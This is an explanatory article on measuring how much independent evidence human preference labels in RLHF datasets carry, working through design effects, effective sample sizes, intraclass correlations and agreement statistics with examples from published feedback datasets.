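# Measuring Effective Rater Independence in Human Feedback Datasets

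## What preference datasets count and what independence means

Human feedback datasets record people's judgements of what AI models write. Developers use these judgements to train models and to compare finished ones. The documentation usually reports the number of labels and sometimes the number of people who supplied them (raters, or annotators). Both numbers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten raters all believe the same confidently stated falsehood, their ten labels provide little more evidence than one, and if a single rater supplies a large part of the dataset, that rater's quirks do not average out.

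The effective number of raters corrects for shared mistakes. It is the number of fully independent raters who would estimate an item's target (the quantity the labels should estimate) as precisely as the actual raters do. The effective sample size makes the same correction for a whole dataset, but counts labels instead of raters. Both numbers are defined only after someone chooses the target and describes how raters come to share mistakes.

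### From a choice to a reward model

Most feedback consists of comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. The recorded choice is a preference label, and the prompt with its two responses is an item. Comparisons suit qualities such as helpfulness, which people recognise more easily than they can define. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind Anthropic's early assistant data, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

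In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the labels to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

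$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses and *r* is the score. Responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. The developer fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of the choices' log probabilities over all labels.

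That sum assumes the labels are independent once the scores are fixed. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, and the product equals the probability of all the labels together only if that assumption holds. The formula also has no term for who gave the label. Liu and colleagues point out that it treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism.

OpenAI ran into the problem while building InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team saved time by asking contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are not independent, because in a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other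 28. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The paper attributes this to the strong correlation between comparisons from one labelling task, with each response used in several separate updates. The overfitting stopped when the team fed in all the pairs from a prompt as one unit.

### Labels, items and raters

The InstructGPT reward data covered 33,207 training prompts, which makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs if no responses tied. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Because of cost, most comparisons received only one label, so the number of labels was nearly the same as the number of comparisons, and neither count indicates how many people made the judgements.

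The numbers of items, raters and labels limit different things. A dataset with few items covers few kinds of prompt, however many labels it has. A dataset with few raters reflects the tastes and blind spots of only those few people. The ratio of labels to items determines how much averaging over raters is possible for a given item. For most items in the InstructGPT data, none was possible.

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset has a different structure but a similar result. Bai and colleagues describe about 162,000 comparisons: 86,000 collected with their first model, 54,000 with responses selected by an early preference model, and 22,000 with models already trained on human feedback. The raters were crowdworkers who talked to the model themselves, on any topic, and chose between two responses at each turn to continue the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons,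 all from the same person on the same subject. When the team looked for its most prolific crowdworkers, it found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole collection, each of them supplied an average of some 6,500 comparisons.

OpenAI's data for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions using a web browser, was also concentrated, like Anthropic's. Five of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data, counting both demonstrations and comparisons.

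Later users of a dataset often cannot see any of this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the RLHF data open to analysis typically contain prompts, responses and labels, often with timestamps, but that rater IDs are not reliably available. Papers can also report different label counts for the same dataset. A table in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists the helpful-and-harmless data as 321,600 samples and gives the annotator only as "Human". That is almost double the number of comparisons in the original paper, perhaps because the table counts the two responses in each pair separately.

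The number of raters, where it is reported, doesn't show what they had in common. Anthropic's researchers wrote to their regular workers daily over Slack and discussed edge cases with the group. OpenAI's contractors passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. These practices are sensible and probably make labels more consistent, but they also spread any bad advice to everyone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add vendors, regions, schedules and exposure to distressing content as conditions that could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and most of the public evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderation, not preference ranking.

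### Three targets

The value of a set of labels depends on what someone wants to learn from it. They may want the right answer on an item, such as which of two proofs is valid or which summary contains no invented fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, the classical results on the wisdom of majorities apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. The right answer may also be somebody's ruling. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes projects in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers' verdict is correct by definition.

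If the target is a population's average preference and 62% of users would choose the first response, the correct value is 62%, and the other 38% have made no mistake. Whether the target is a fact or an average preference affects who should do the rating. Coyne argues that expertise helps with factual questions, whereas raters who stand in for a community need to be representative of it but need no special qualification.

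Developers often want a ranking of models rather than either of these. They want to know whether model A beats model B across the prompts that people actually send.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen users of a chatbot compare the same two answers to a medical question, one written by model A and the other by model B, and 620 prefer A's. These labels measure the users' average preference on this item to within about three percentage points. They are much weaker evidence about which answer is correct. If A's answer is fluent but recommends the wrong dose, all 620 may have missed the error, and another 1,000 users would probably miss it too. The labels are also nearly useless for ranking the models, because they cover only one prompt.

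If ten people each compare the two models on 100 prompts, with no prompt repeated, the dataset again has 1,000 labels. The ranking now reflects a broad sample of prompts, but only ten people's judgments. As a survey of users' preferences, the dataset has ten respondents, with only one opinion on each prompt.

Advice about how many raters are enough therefore applies to one target at a time. In a pairwise evaluation of text-to-speech systems for Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings became stable at 100 to 200 raters. Five systems needed about 200 raters and seven needed about 100 to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the leaderboard from the full data. This tests only stability. If every rater shared an irrelevant preference for louder voices, the leaderboard would become stable just as quickly, but its order would be wrong.

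### A model of a rating

To say what raters share, it helps to split a rating into parts. Let the rating be a number for how strongly rater *r* favours the first response over the second on item *i*. A preference label keeps only the side of zero on which that number falls. (Anthropic's interface did record strength of preference, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.) The rating is then

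$$y_{ir} = \mu + t_i + c_i + b_r + e_{ir}$$

- *μ* is the overall mean across items and raters.
- *t*ᵢ is the item's true value: how far its target lies above or below the average item's.
- *c*ᵢ is the shared error, the part of the departure from the target that raters have in common on this item. A fabricated citation that looks real to everyone belongs here.
- *b*ᵣ is the rater's own tendency, which follows that person from item to item, such as a habit of picking whichever response comes first.
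- *e*ᵢᵣ is individual noise: this rater misread this item, or was tired.

Each part after *μ* averages zero, and the parts are uncorrelated. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same decomposition. It treats a label as the sum of the true label, an item error, a stable tendency of the annotator and situational noise. Its example of item error is an ambiguous claim on which both annotators make the same mistake.

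The true value and the shared error both belong to the item, and both enter every rater's rating in full. Agreement coefficients, which measure how closely raters' ratings match, rise with either one. The choice of target determines what counts as true value and what counts as shared error. Where a preference has no correct answer, "error" means departure from the chosen target and implies no fault in the rater. Suppose a rater pool, a group recruited through one channel or working under the same instructions, likes blunt replies more than the public does. With the same labels, that extra liking is shared error if the target is the public's average preference, but part of the true value if the target is the pool's own average preference.

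For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. By the evaluation standard, the training labels would share an error on any item where the more helpful response was the less truthful one, even if every rater followed the instructions perfectly.

Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without holding a stable view, or build one on the spot from the wording and layout. Random answers add noise individual to each rater, but wording that sways many raters the same way produces shared error. In two datasets of human judgements, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of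 prompts. Purely random answers are unlikely to explain such a pattern.

### Conditional independence

Raters who know their subject will agree with each other, so independence cannot mean that their labels are unrelated. It means that the labels are unrelated once the true answer is known, and this is conditional independence. For a question with two possible answers, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) writes the assumption as a product, following a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

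$$P(s_1, \dots, s_K \mid \text{truth}) = P(s_1 \mid \text{truth}) \times \cdots \times P(s_K \mid \text{truth})$$

where *s*₁ to *s*_K are the labels of *K* raters. Take three raters who are each right 80% of the time. Under the product rule all three are wrong together on 0.8% of items (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, all three are wrong together on 20%. Each rater's accuracy is the same in both cases, which is why *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that accurate measurements do not guarantee conditional independence.

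In the rating model, knowing the truth means knowing *μ* and *t*ᵢ. Subtracting them from a rating leaves *c*ᵢ + *b*ᵣ + *e*ᵢᵣ. Two raters of the same item share *c*ᵢ, so conditional independence fails whenever this shared error varies from item to item. One rater's labels on different items are also dependent, because they all contain the same *b*ᵣ. Both kinds of dependence contribute to the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an estimate.

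The assumption is hard for preference data to satisfy. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states it for people who code texts. Each coder's mistakes must be independent, and the text may influence the coding only through the true label. For raters comparing two chatbot responses, this would mean that length, polish and a confident tone affect them only to the extent that these qualities make a response better.

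Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors are independent given the truth only if the truth is the latest common cause of their votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence, which every juror has seen and which may mislead them all. Raters likewise share the text on the screen as their evidence. Adding more raters can establish what the text suggests to people like them, but not whether it is misleading.

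Independence does not guarantee accuracy. If every rater favours the first response by the same amount on every item, the bias becomes part of *μ*, and the raters can be perfectly independent even though their average is wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise distinguish a systematic shift, which averaging does not remove even when annotations are independent, from correlation between raters, which makes the average less precise.

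Because the parts of a rating are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. A running example sets that total at 1:

| Part of the rating | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| True value of the item (*t*ᵢ) | 0.30 |
| Shared error on the item (*c*ᵢ) | 0.15 |
| Everything specific to the rater (*b*ᵣ and *e*ᵢᵣ together) | 0.55 |

These shares are invented for illustration, and real ones are scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. They use the term to mean the share of variance between groups of raters working under common conditions.

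## How shared error and repeated raters reduce the evidence

When several people judge the same item, researchers usually average their ratings or, with preference labels, take the majority. The rule for the variance of a sum is enough to calculate how much error remains when the raters share some mistakes.

### The variance of an average

Let *n* raters judge one item, and call the distance between a person's rating and the target that person's error. Suppose every error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is then the sum of *n* variances, each σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each ρσ² (every pair counts twice). Dividing by *n*² turns the sum into an average:

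$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

When raters are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*, so the bracketed term is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22.5% wider. If some pairs of raters are more correlated than others, the formula still holds with the average correlation over all pairs, as long as the variances are equal.

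Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

In the running example, the error variance is 0.70, of which 0.15 is shared between raters and 0.55 is specific to each rater. The correlation between two raters' errors is therefore 0.15/0.70, or 0.214. Ten raters have a design effect of 2.93, so they are equivalent to about 3.4 independent raters. The average of *n* raters has error variance 0.15 + 0.55/*n*. Adding raters shrinks only the second term, so no number of raters is equivalent to more than about 4.7 independent ones.

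| Raters on the item | Error variance of their average | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.205 | 3.4 |
| 22 | 0.175 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 0.156 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.150 | 4.7 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) described such ceilings in decision analysis. Their paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors have a joint distribution, mainly the normal case. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

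### How many raters a given precision requires

Someone planning a study usually has the opposite problem: how many correlated raters does it take to match *n*₀ independent ones? Setting the effective number equal to *n*₀ and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

As *n*₀ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the required number of raters grows without limit. In the running example, matching four independent raters takes 22 people, matching 4.5 takes 99, and no number of people can match five.

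In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) derives the same expression for comparisons between two models. If people prefer one model 55% of the time, it takes 1,051 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.0001 between judgments raises that to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of judgments is enough, because they can't provide more evidence than 1,000 independent judgments would.

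These figures are a worst case. Lee puts all the judgments into a single cluster in which each one correlates equally with every other, whereas real judgments fall into many smaller clusters, where the same correlation has less effect. Lee also checked data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Allowing judgments on the same prompt to correlate produced inflation below 0.1% for 99% of model pairs. Lee concludes that correlation is negligible in these data, but the check supports a narrower conclusion because Arena prompts rarely repeat, so most clusters contained a single judgment. Clustering by prompt also leaves out any dependence between one visitor's judgments on different prompts.

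### Three correlations with the same symbol

Statisticians write ρ for the correlation within any kind of group, and preference data contain several kinds.

Raters who judge the same item share that item's error, *c*ᵢ, which produces the correlation of 0.214 above. This shared error limits how well the raters can estimate one item's target, and its effect grows with the number of raters per item.

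A single rater's labels on different items share that rater's tendency, *b*ᵣ. So far, the 0.55 in the running example has combined this tendency with individual noise. From here on, 0.05 of it is the tendency and 0.50 is the noise, so two labels by the same rater on different items have a correlation of 0.05. This correlation affects averages over the whole dataset, and its effect grows with the number of labels per rater.

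Raters in the same pool share working conditions, which can also make labels by different people on different items resemble each other. The rating model has no term for this effect. If a dataset draws on only one pool, a shift shared by all its raters becomes part of the overall mean *μ* and cannot be detected from the labels alone.

The size of the group matters as much as the correlation. Ten raters on an item with a correlation of 0.214 have a design effect of 2.9. If one rater supplies 1,000 labels and the correlation between them is only 0.05, the design effect is 51, so those labels are worth about 20 independent ones for estimating a dataset average.

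### Items and raters together

A dataset average, such as the mean strength of preference for model A over model B, can suffer from repeated items and repeated raters at once. The data are crossed: every label belongs to an item and also to a rater. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of an average of *N* such labels. In the notation used here it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\nu_{\text{item}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \nu_{\text{rater}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{e}}{N}, \qquad \nu_{\text{rater}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r n_r^2$$

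where *n*ᵣ is the number of labels from rater *r*, and ν for items has the same form. To interpret ν for raters, pick a label at random and count how many labels its rater supplied: ν is the average count. It equals 1 if nobody labels more than once.

If the target is the average over all the prompts that people might send, the item variance includes both the true value and the shared error, 0.45 in total. A different draw of prompts would have brought different values of both. The total variance in the example is 1, so the design effect is

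$$1 + 0.45\,(\nu_{\text{item}}-1) + 0.05\,(\nu_{\text{rater}}-1)$$

which is Kish's formula with one term for items and another for raters. Here is what it gives for four ways of collecting 1,000 labels:

| Who labels what | ν for items | ν for raters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, each with a different prompt | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 people, each with 100 different prompts | 1 | 100 | 5.95 | 168 |
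| 10 people, all with the same 100 prompts | 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 people, all with the same prompt | 1,000 | 1 | 450.6 | 2.2 |

When 1,000 people judge the same prompt, their labels provide about as much information as two independent labels for comparing the models, though they still count as 1,000 for estimating the average preference on that prompt. Having ten people judge the same 100 prompts, rather than different ones, also reduces the effective sample size, from 168 to 100. But without any overlap, nobody could estimate how correlated raters' judgments of the same item are.

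In large datasets, ν can be very large. Owen gives the example of the Netflix dataset of over 100 million movie ratings, where ν is about 646 for customers and about 56,200 for movies. If differences between movies made up just 1% of the variance, they alone would multiply the variance of the average rating by more than 500.

### Unequal workloads

Rater workloads in preference datasets tend to be very uneven. For example, a few crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's comparisons. With workloads this uneven, the average cluster size is not a reasonable substitute for the actual sizes, although *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* repeats Kish's advice to use it when clusters differ in size.

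Suppose ten raters supply 1,000 labels on 1,000 different prompts, with one rater supplying 550 and the others 50 each. Then ν for raters is (550² + 9 × 50²)/1,000, or 325, so the design effect is 17.2 and the effective sample size is 58. Using the average workload of 100 instead would give an effective sample size of 168, the same as if the workloads were equal.

Medical researchers reached the same correction through trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. The version in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* needs only the mean cluster size *n̄* and the coefficient of variation CV (the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean), and it works for yes-or-no outcomes as well as continuous ones:

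$$\text{design effect} = 1+\{(CV^2+1)\,\bar n-1\}\rho$$

The term (CV² + 1)*n̄* equals ν. In the example, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 1.5 and *n̄* is 100, so the term is 3.25 × 100, which is again 325.

Reweighting can recover some of the loss. Kerry and Bland compared weighting the cluster averages equally, by cluster size, and to minimise the variance. According to *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*, a scoping review, minimum-variance weights required the smallest sample. For the ten raters above, giving each person's average equal weight raises the effective sample size from 58 to about 149, and the best possible weights raise it to 150. This helps only if the analysis uses the weights; when a reward model is fitted to the raw labels, more than half the evidence still comes from one person.

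All of this assumes that the most frequent raters are no more idiosyncratic than the rest. Owen warns that if they are more idiosyncratic, an estimate of rater variance that weights all raters equally will understate the uncertainty.

### Estimating an intraclass correlation

The calculations so far took the variance shares as given. With real data they have to come from the ratings, and the standard tool is analysis of variance. In the simplest design, each of *n* items receives *k* ratings, and every item has different raters. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* defines the two quantities needed:

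$$MS_{\text{between}} = \frac{k}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2, \qquad MS_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum_i\sum_j(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2$$

Here *ȳ*ᵢ is the average rating of item *i* and *ȳ* is the average of all ratings. The within-item mean square estimates how much ratings of the same item vary. The between-item mean square is harder to interpret, because item averages would differ a little by chance even if all items were alike. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain, its expected value is *k* times the item variance plus the within-item variance. Subtracting the within-item mean square and dividing by *k* therefore leaves an estimate of the item variance. The ICC is that estimate divided by the total variance:

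$$ICC = \frac{MS_{\text{between}}-MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}}+(k-1)MS_{\text{within}}}$$

If the same raters judge every item, the variation within items can be split further into differences between the raters' average levels (MS_rater) and a residual (MS_res). The analyst then has to decide whether a difference in level counts as error. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, the standard guide, distinguish three designs, each with one coefficient for a single rating and another for the average of *k* ratings. They apply all six to the same small dataset of four judges rating six items:

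| Form | Design | Formula for a single rating | Single rating | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1) | Different raters for each item | (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (*k* − 1)MS_within) | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| ICC(2) | Same raters throughout; differences in level count as error | (MS_between − MS_res) / (MS_between + (*k* − 1)MS_res + *k*(MS_rater − MS_res)/*n*) | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| ICC(3) | Same raters throughout; differences in level do not count | (MS_between − MS_res) / (MS_between + (*k* − 1)MS_res) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

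The mean squares were 11.24 between items, 6.26 within items, 32.49 between judges and 1.02 for the residual. The judges ordered the items in much the same way but used very different parts of the scale. A paper that reports "the ICC" of these data without naming the form could mean anything from 0.17 to 0.91. (The figures for an average follow from those for a single rating by the Spearman-Brown formula.)

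Methodologists disagree about how to choose an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Shrout and Fleiss tie ICC(3) to fixed raters, meaning that the judges in the study are the only ones of interest. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark reply that this is seldom if ever true, because raters almost always come from a larger pool. They treat whether differences in level matter as a separate question, which depends on how people will use the ratings. They also worry that researchers will pick whichever coefficient looks best. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-rating forms. If the values are close, the raters do not differ much in level, and if ICC(3) is clearly larger than ICC(2), they do. Reporting all three would also make it harder to pick a coefficient for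 its favorable result.

Ratings of AI output can show the same gap. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks for emotional text, three annotators had mean ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Pearson correlations between pairs of annotators were about 0.17, which the team at first took as evidence of low but positive agreement. But Pearson correlation ignores differences in annotators' mean ratings. ICC(2), which accounts for them, was 0.116 for a single rating and 0.282 for the average of three.

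Preference datasets rarely have the layout these formulas require, because raters usually overlap on only some items and items differ in how many ratings they get. Ten Hove and colleagues handle the uneven numbers by replacing *k* with the harmonic mean number of raters per item, which gives more weight to items with few ratings. If one item has two raters and another has six, the harmonic mean is three, while the ordinary mean is four. When raters overlap only partly, an item can also score well just because its raters were lenient. To account for this, they add a fraction *q* of the rater variance to the error, where *q* is zero if every rater rates every item and rises to one over the harmonic mean if no two items share a rater.

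No correction helps when each item has only one rating. Ten Hove and colleagues put the minimum at two raters per item, or three for accurate estimates. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single label, so they provide no estimate of what raters share on an item. They could still be used to estimate the correlation among one rater's labels, by running the same analysis of variance with labels grouped by rater instead of by item. This requires that the dataset records rater IDs and that items were assigned to raters at random. Without random assignment, a rater who received one-sided items would appear to have a strong tendency.

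Grouping by item also cannot separate variance in the true value from variance in the shared error, however many ratings are collected. The item variance includes both, so in the running example ICC(2) would be 0.45 instead of 0.214. The 0.45 is correct for the dataset average above, but using it for one item's target would wrongly put the ceiling at 2.2 raters instead of 4.7.

### Yes-or-no labels

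The same ideas apply to preference labels, which have only two values, once those values are coded as 0 and 1. Shrout and Fleiss cite earlier work in which this coding gave acceptable results for at least one of their ICC forms, the average-rating version of ICC(3).

The correlation between two raters' mistakes depends on how often both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *p* and both are wrong with probability *q*₂, then

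$$\rho = \frac{q_2-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Two raters who are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4% of items if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 8%, the correlation between their errors is (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.25. If every pair of raters has this correlation, any number of raters will provide no more evidence than four independent ones.

With many ratings per item, researchers can calculate the design effect directly from the spread of the votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this with AI judges that each rated every item ten times. The method takes the fraction of ratings that accepted each response, then compares the variance of those fractions with *p*(1 − *p*)/10, the value for ten independent ratings. It does this separately for correct and incorrect responses, because mixing them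 would make the real difference between good and bad responses look like correlated error. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. These figures are for repeated ratings by the same model and don't show how alike ten people's ratings are, but the calculation would be the same for human votes.

An ICC for choices is not comparable with an ICC for ratings of strength. If errors are normally distributed and two responses are truly tied, an error correlation of 0.214 between strength ratings becomes about 0.14 between choices, because a choice keeps only the sign of the rating. The ceiling rises from 4.7 to about 7.3, but it is now in units of independent choices, each of which carries less information than a rating.

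### What the label is about

How the outcome is coded can hide a rater effect. Suppose a third of raters choose the longer response 70% of the time, a third 50% and a third 30%, and the interface places the longer response on the left or right at random. If the outcome is coded as "left or right", every rater chooses left half the time, so the ICC is zero.

When the same clicks are coded as "longer or shorter", their ICC is about 0.11. This is the variance of the three rates, 0.027, divided by the total variance of a choice that is evenly split overall, 0.25. With 100 labels per rater, the design effect is 11.6, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 87 independent labels.

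Both codings are valid, but they answer different questions. A rater can have a consistent preference about length without consistently favouring one position. In the rating model, *b*ᵣ is a rater's tendency to favour the first response, so a length preference is counted as individual noise, *e*ᵢᵣ, even though it persists across items. An analyst who wants to know whether model A beats model B should therefore code each label as a choice of A or B. If A usually writes longer answers, raters' length preferences will then appear as differences in how often they choose A.

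In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators rated eight systems on the same 290 test cases, giving 6,960 ratings. The differences between systems were large compared with the leftover variation between individual ratings (an F ratio of 18.6, where values near 1 suggest no difference). But the annotators also disagreed about which systems were good. When the differences between systems were compared with that disagreement instead, the F ratio fell to 0.59 and the ranking had no statistical support. The paper argues that the second comparison is right if the annotators are a sample from a larger population, and it is hard to see how else one could generalise beyond three people. With only three annotators the test is weak, so it does not show that the systems were equally good.

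### Pools, and why precision is not accuracy

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply Kish's formula to whole workforces. In their illustration, 1,000 raters supply one label each and work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much evidence as about 48 independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 25.

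The figure of 48 is an illustration rather than a finding. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had no measured correlation for RLHF annotators and chose 0.1 to show how the formula behaves, though they point to other clustered data on human attitudes in which such correlations can be substantial. The result depends heavily on this choice. At 0.01, the same workforce would have an effective size of 334.

Many small groups are better than a few large ones, whatever the exact correlation. With five groups and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters cannot exceed 50, however many people each group hires. The same 1,000 raters in 50 groups of 20 would be worth about 345 independent raters.

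An effective sample size does not measure how far strain on raters shifts the average label. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters under strain, and that strain raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ. The average then shifts by *f*δ. If 20% of labels are affected and the probability rises by 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 instead. A reward model that fitted this split exactly would score the favoured response 0.12 points above an equally good one. Because *f*δ does not depend on the correlation between raters, the shift is three percentage points whether or not they are independent.

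Correlation does affect whether anyone would notice the three-point shift. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of the percentage is 1.6 points, so the shift is barely detectable to someone who knows the answer should be 50%. With an effective sample size of 48, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the shift can't be distinguished from sampling noise. Collecting 100,000 independent labels under the same conditions would raise the effective sample size to 100,000 and narrow the 95% confidence interval to between 52.7% and 53.3%, which excludes the right answer.

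## Why agreement between raters does not measure independence

Papers that introduce a preference dataset often report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how closely the raters' labels match. Calculating it requires two or more labels on the same item, but not the correct answers. Raters can agree because they make the same mistake, as well as because they are right, so agreement does not measure how much independent evidence their labels contain.

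### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose raters A and B each judge the same 100 items:

| | B chooses first response | B chooses second response |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses first response | 45 | 15 |
| A chooses second response | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 70% of items. But each chose the first response 60% of the time, so they would agree on 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) even if their choices were unrelated. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most it could have been:

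$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.70-0.52}{1-0.52} = 0.375$$

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels. Of the 200 labels here, 120 favour the first response, so two labels drawn at random differ 48.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.482, or 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works when items have different numbers of raters.

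The correction for chance matters most when nearly all labels are the same. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems use remembered preferences, had two annotators check its test materials. On one check they agreed on 97.75% of labels, but kappa was −0.010 because they would be expected to agree on 97.77% by chance.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions Krippendorff set for alpha to indicate reliability. Raters must work independently from the same instructions, be interchangeable, and judge items whose correct answers are unknown. "Independently" here means separately, since raters who confer can raise their agreement without judging any better. But raters who work separately can still make correlated errors, because they read the same text. Elangovan and colleagues point out that agreement measures are not designed to detect systematic errors,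 which recur each time someone repeats the labelling.

The table above gives a kappa of 0.375 but is compatible with very different correlations between the raters' errors. If every item has a right answer, exactly one rater is wrong on each of the 30 disagreements, and we can assume each is wrong on 15. The table does not show how many of the 70 shared answers are also wrong. If 3 are wrong, each rater is wrong on 18 items in total and the correlation between their errors is about −0.02. If 20 are wrong, each rater is wrong on 35 items and the correlation is 0.34.

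### The Spearman-Brown formula

With several raters per item, researchers usually want to know the reliability of the average. Let *R* be the reliability of a single rating, the share of variance that lies between items. Averaging *k* raters leaves the variance between items unchanged and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{R}{R+(1-R)/k} = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

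This is the Spearman-Brown formula. In the running example *R* is 0.45, so ten raters have a reliability of 4.5/5.05, or 0.89. If another ten people from the same pool rated the same items, their averages would correlate with the first group's at about 0.89.

The Spearman-Brown denominator has the same form as the design effect, with *R* in place of ρ, but the two correlations measure different things. In the design effect for an item's target, ρ is the correlation between raters' errors, 0.214, and a higher value means more lost information. *R* is the correlation between the ratings themselves, 0.45, and Spearman-Brown treats all of it as signal, including the 0.15 that is shared error.

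To find how well the average tracks the truth, only the true value should count as signal:

$$\text{squared correlation with the truth} = \frac{0.30}{0.30+0.15+0.55/k}$$

For ten raters this is 0.30/0.505, or 0.59. It can never exceed 0.30/0.45, or 0.67.

| Raters per item | Reliability | Squared correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
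| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
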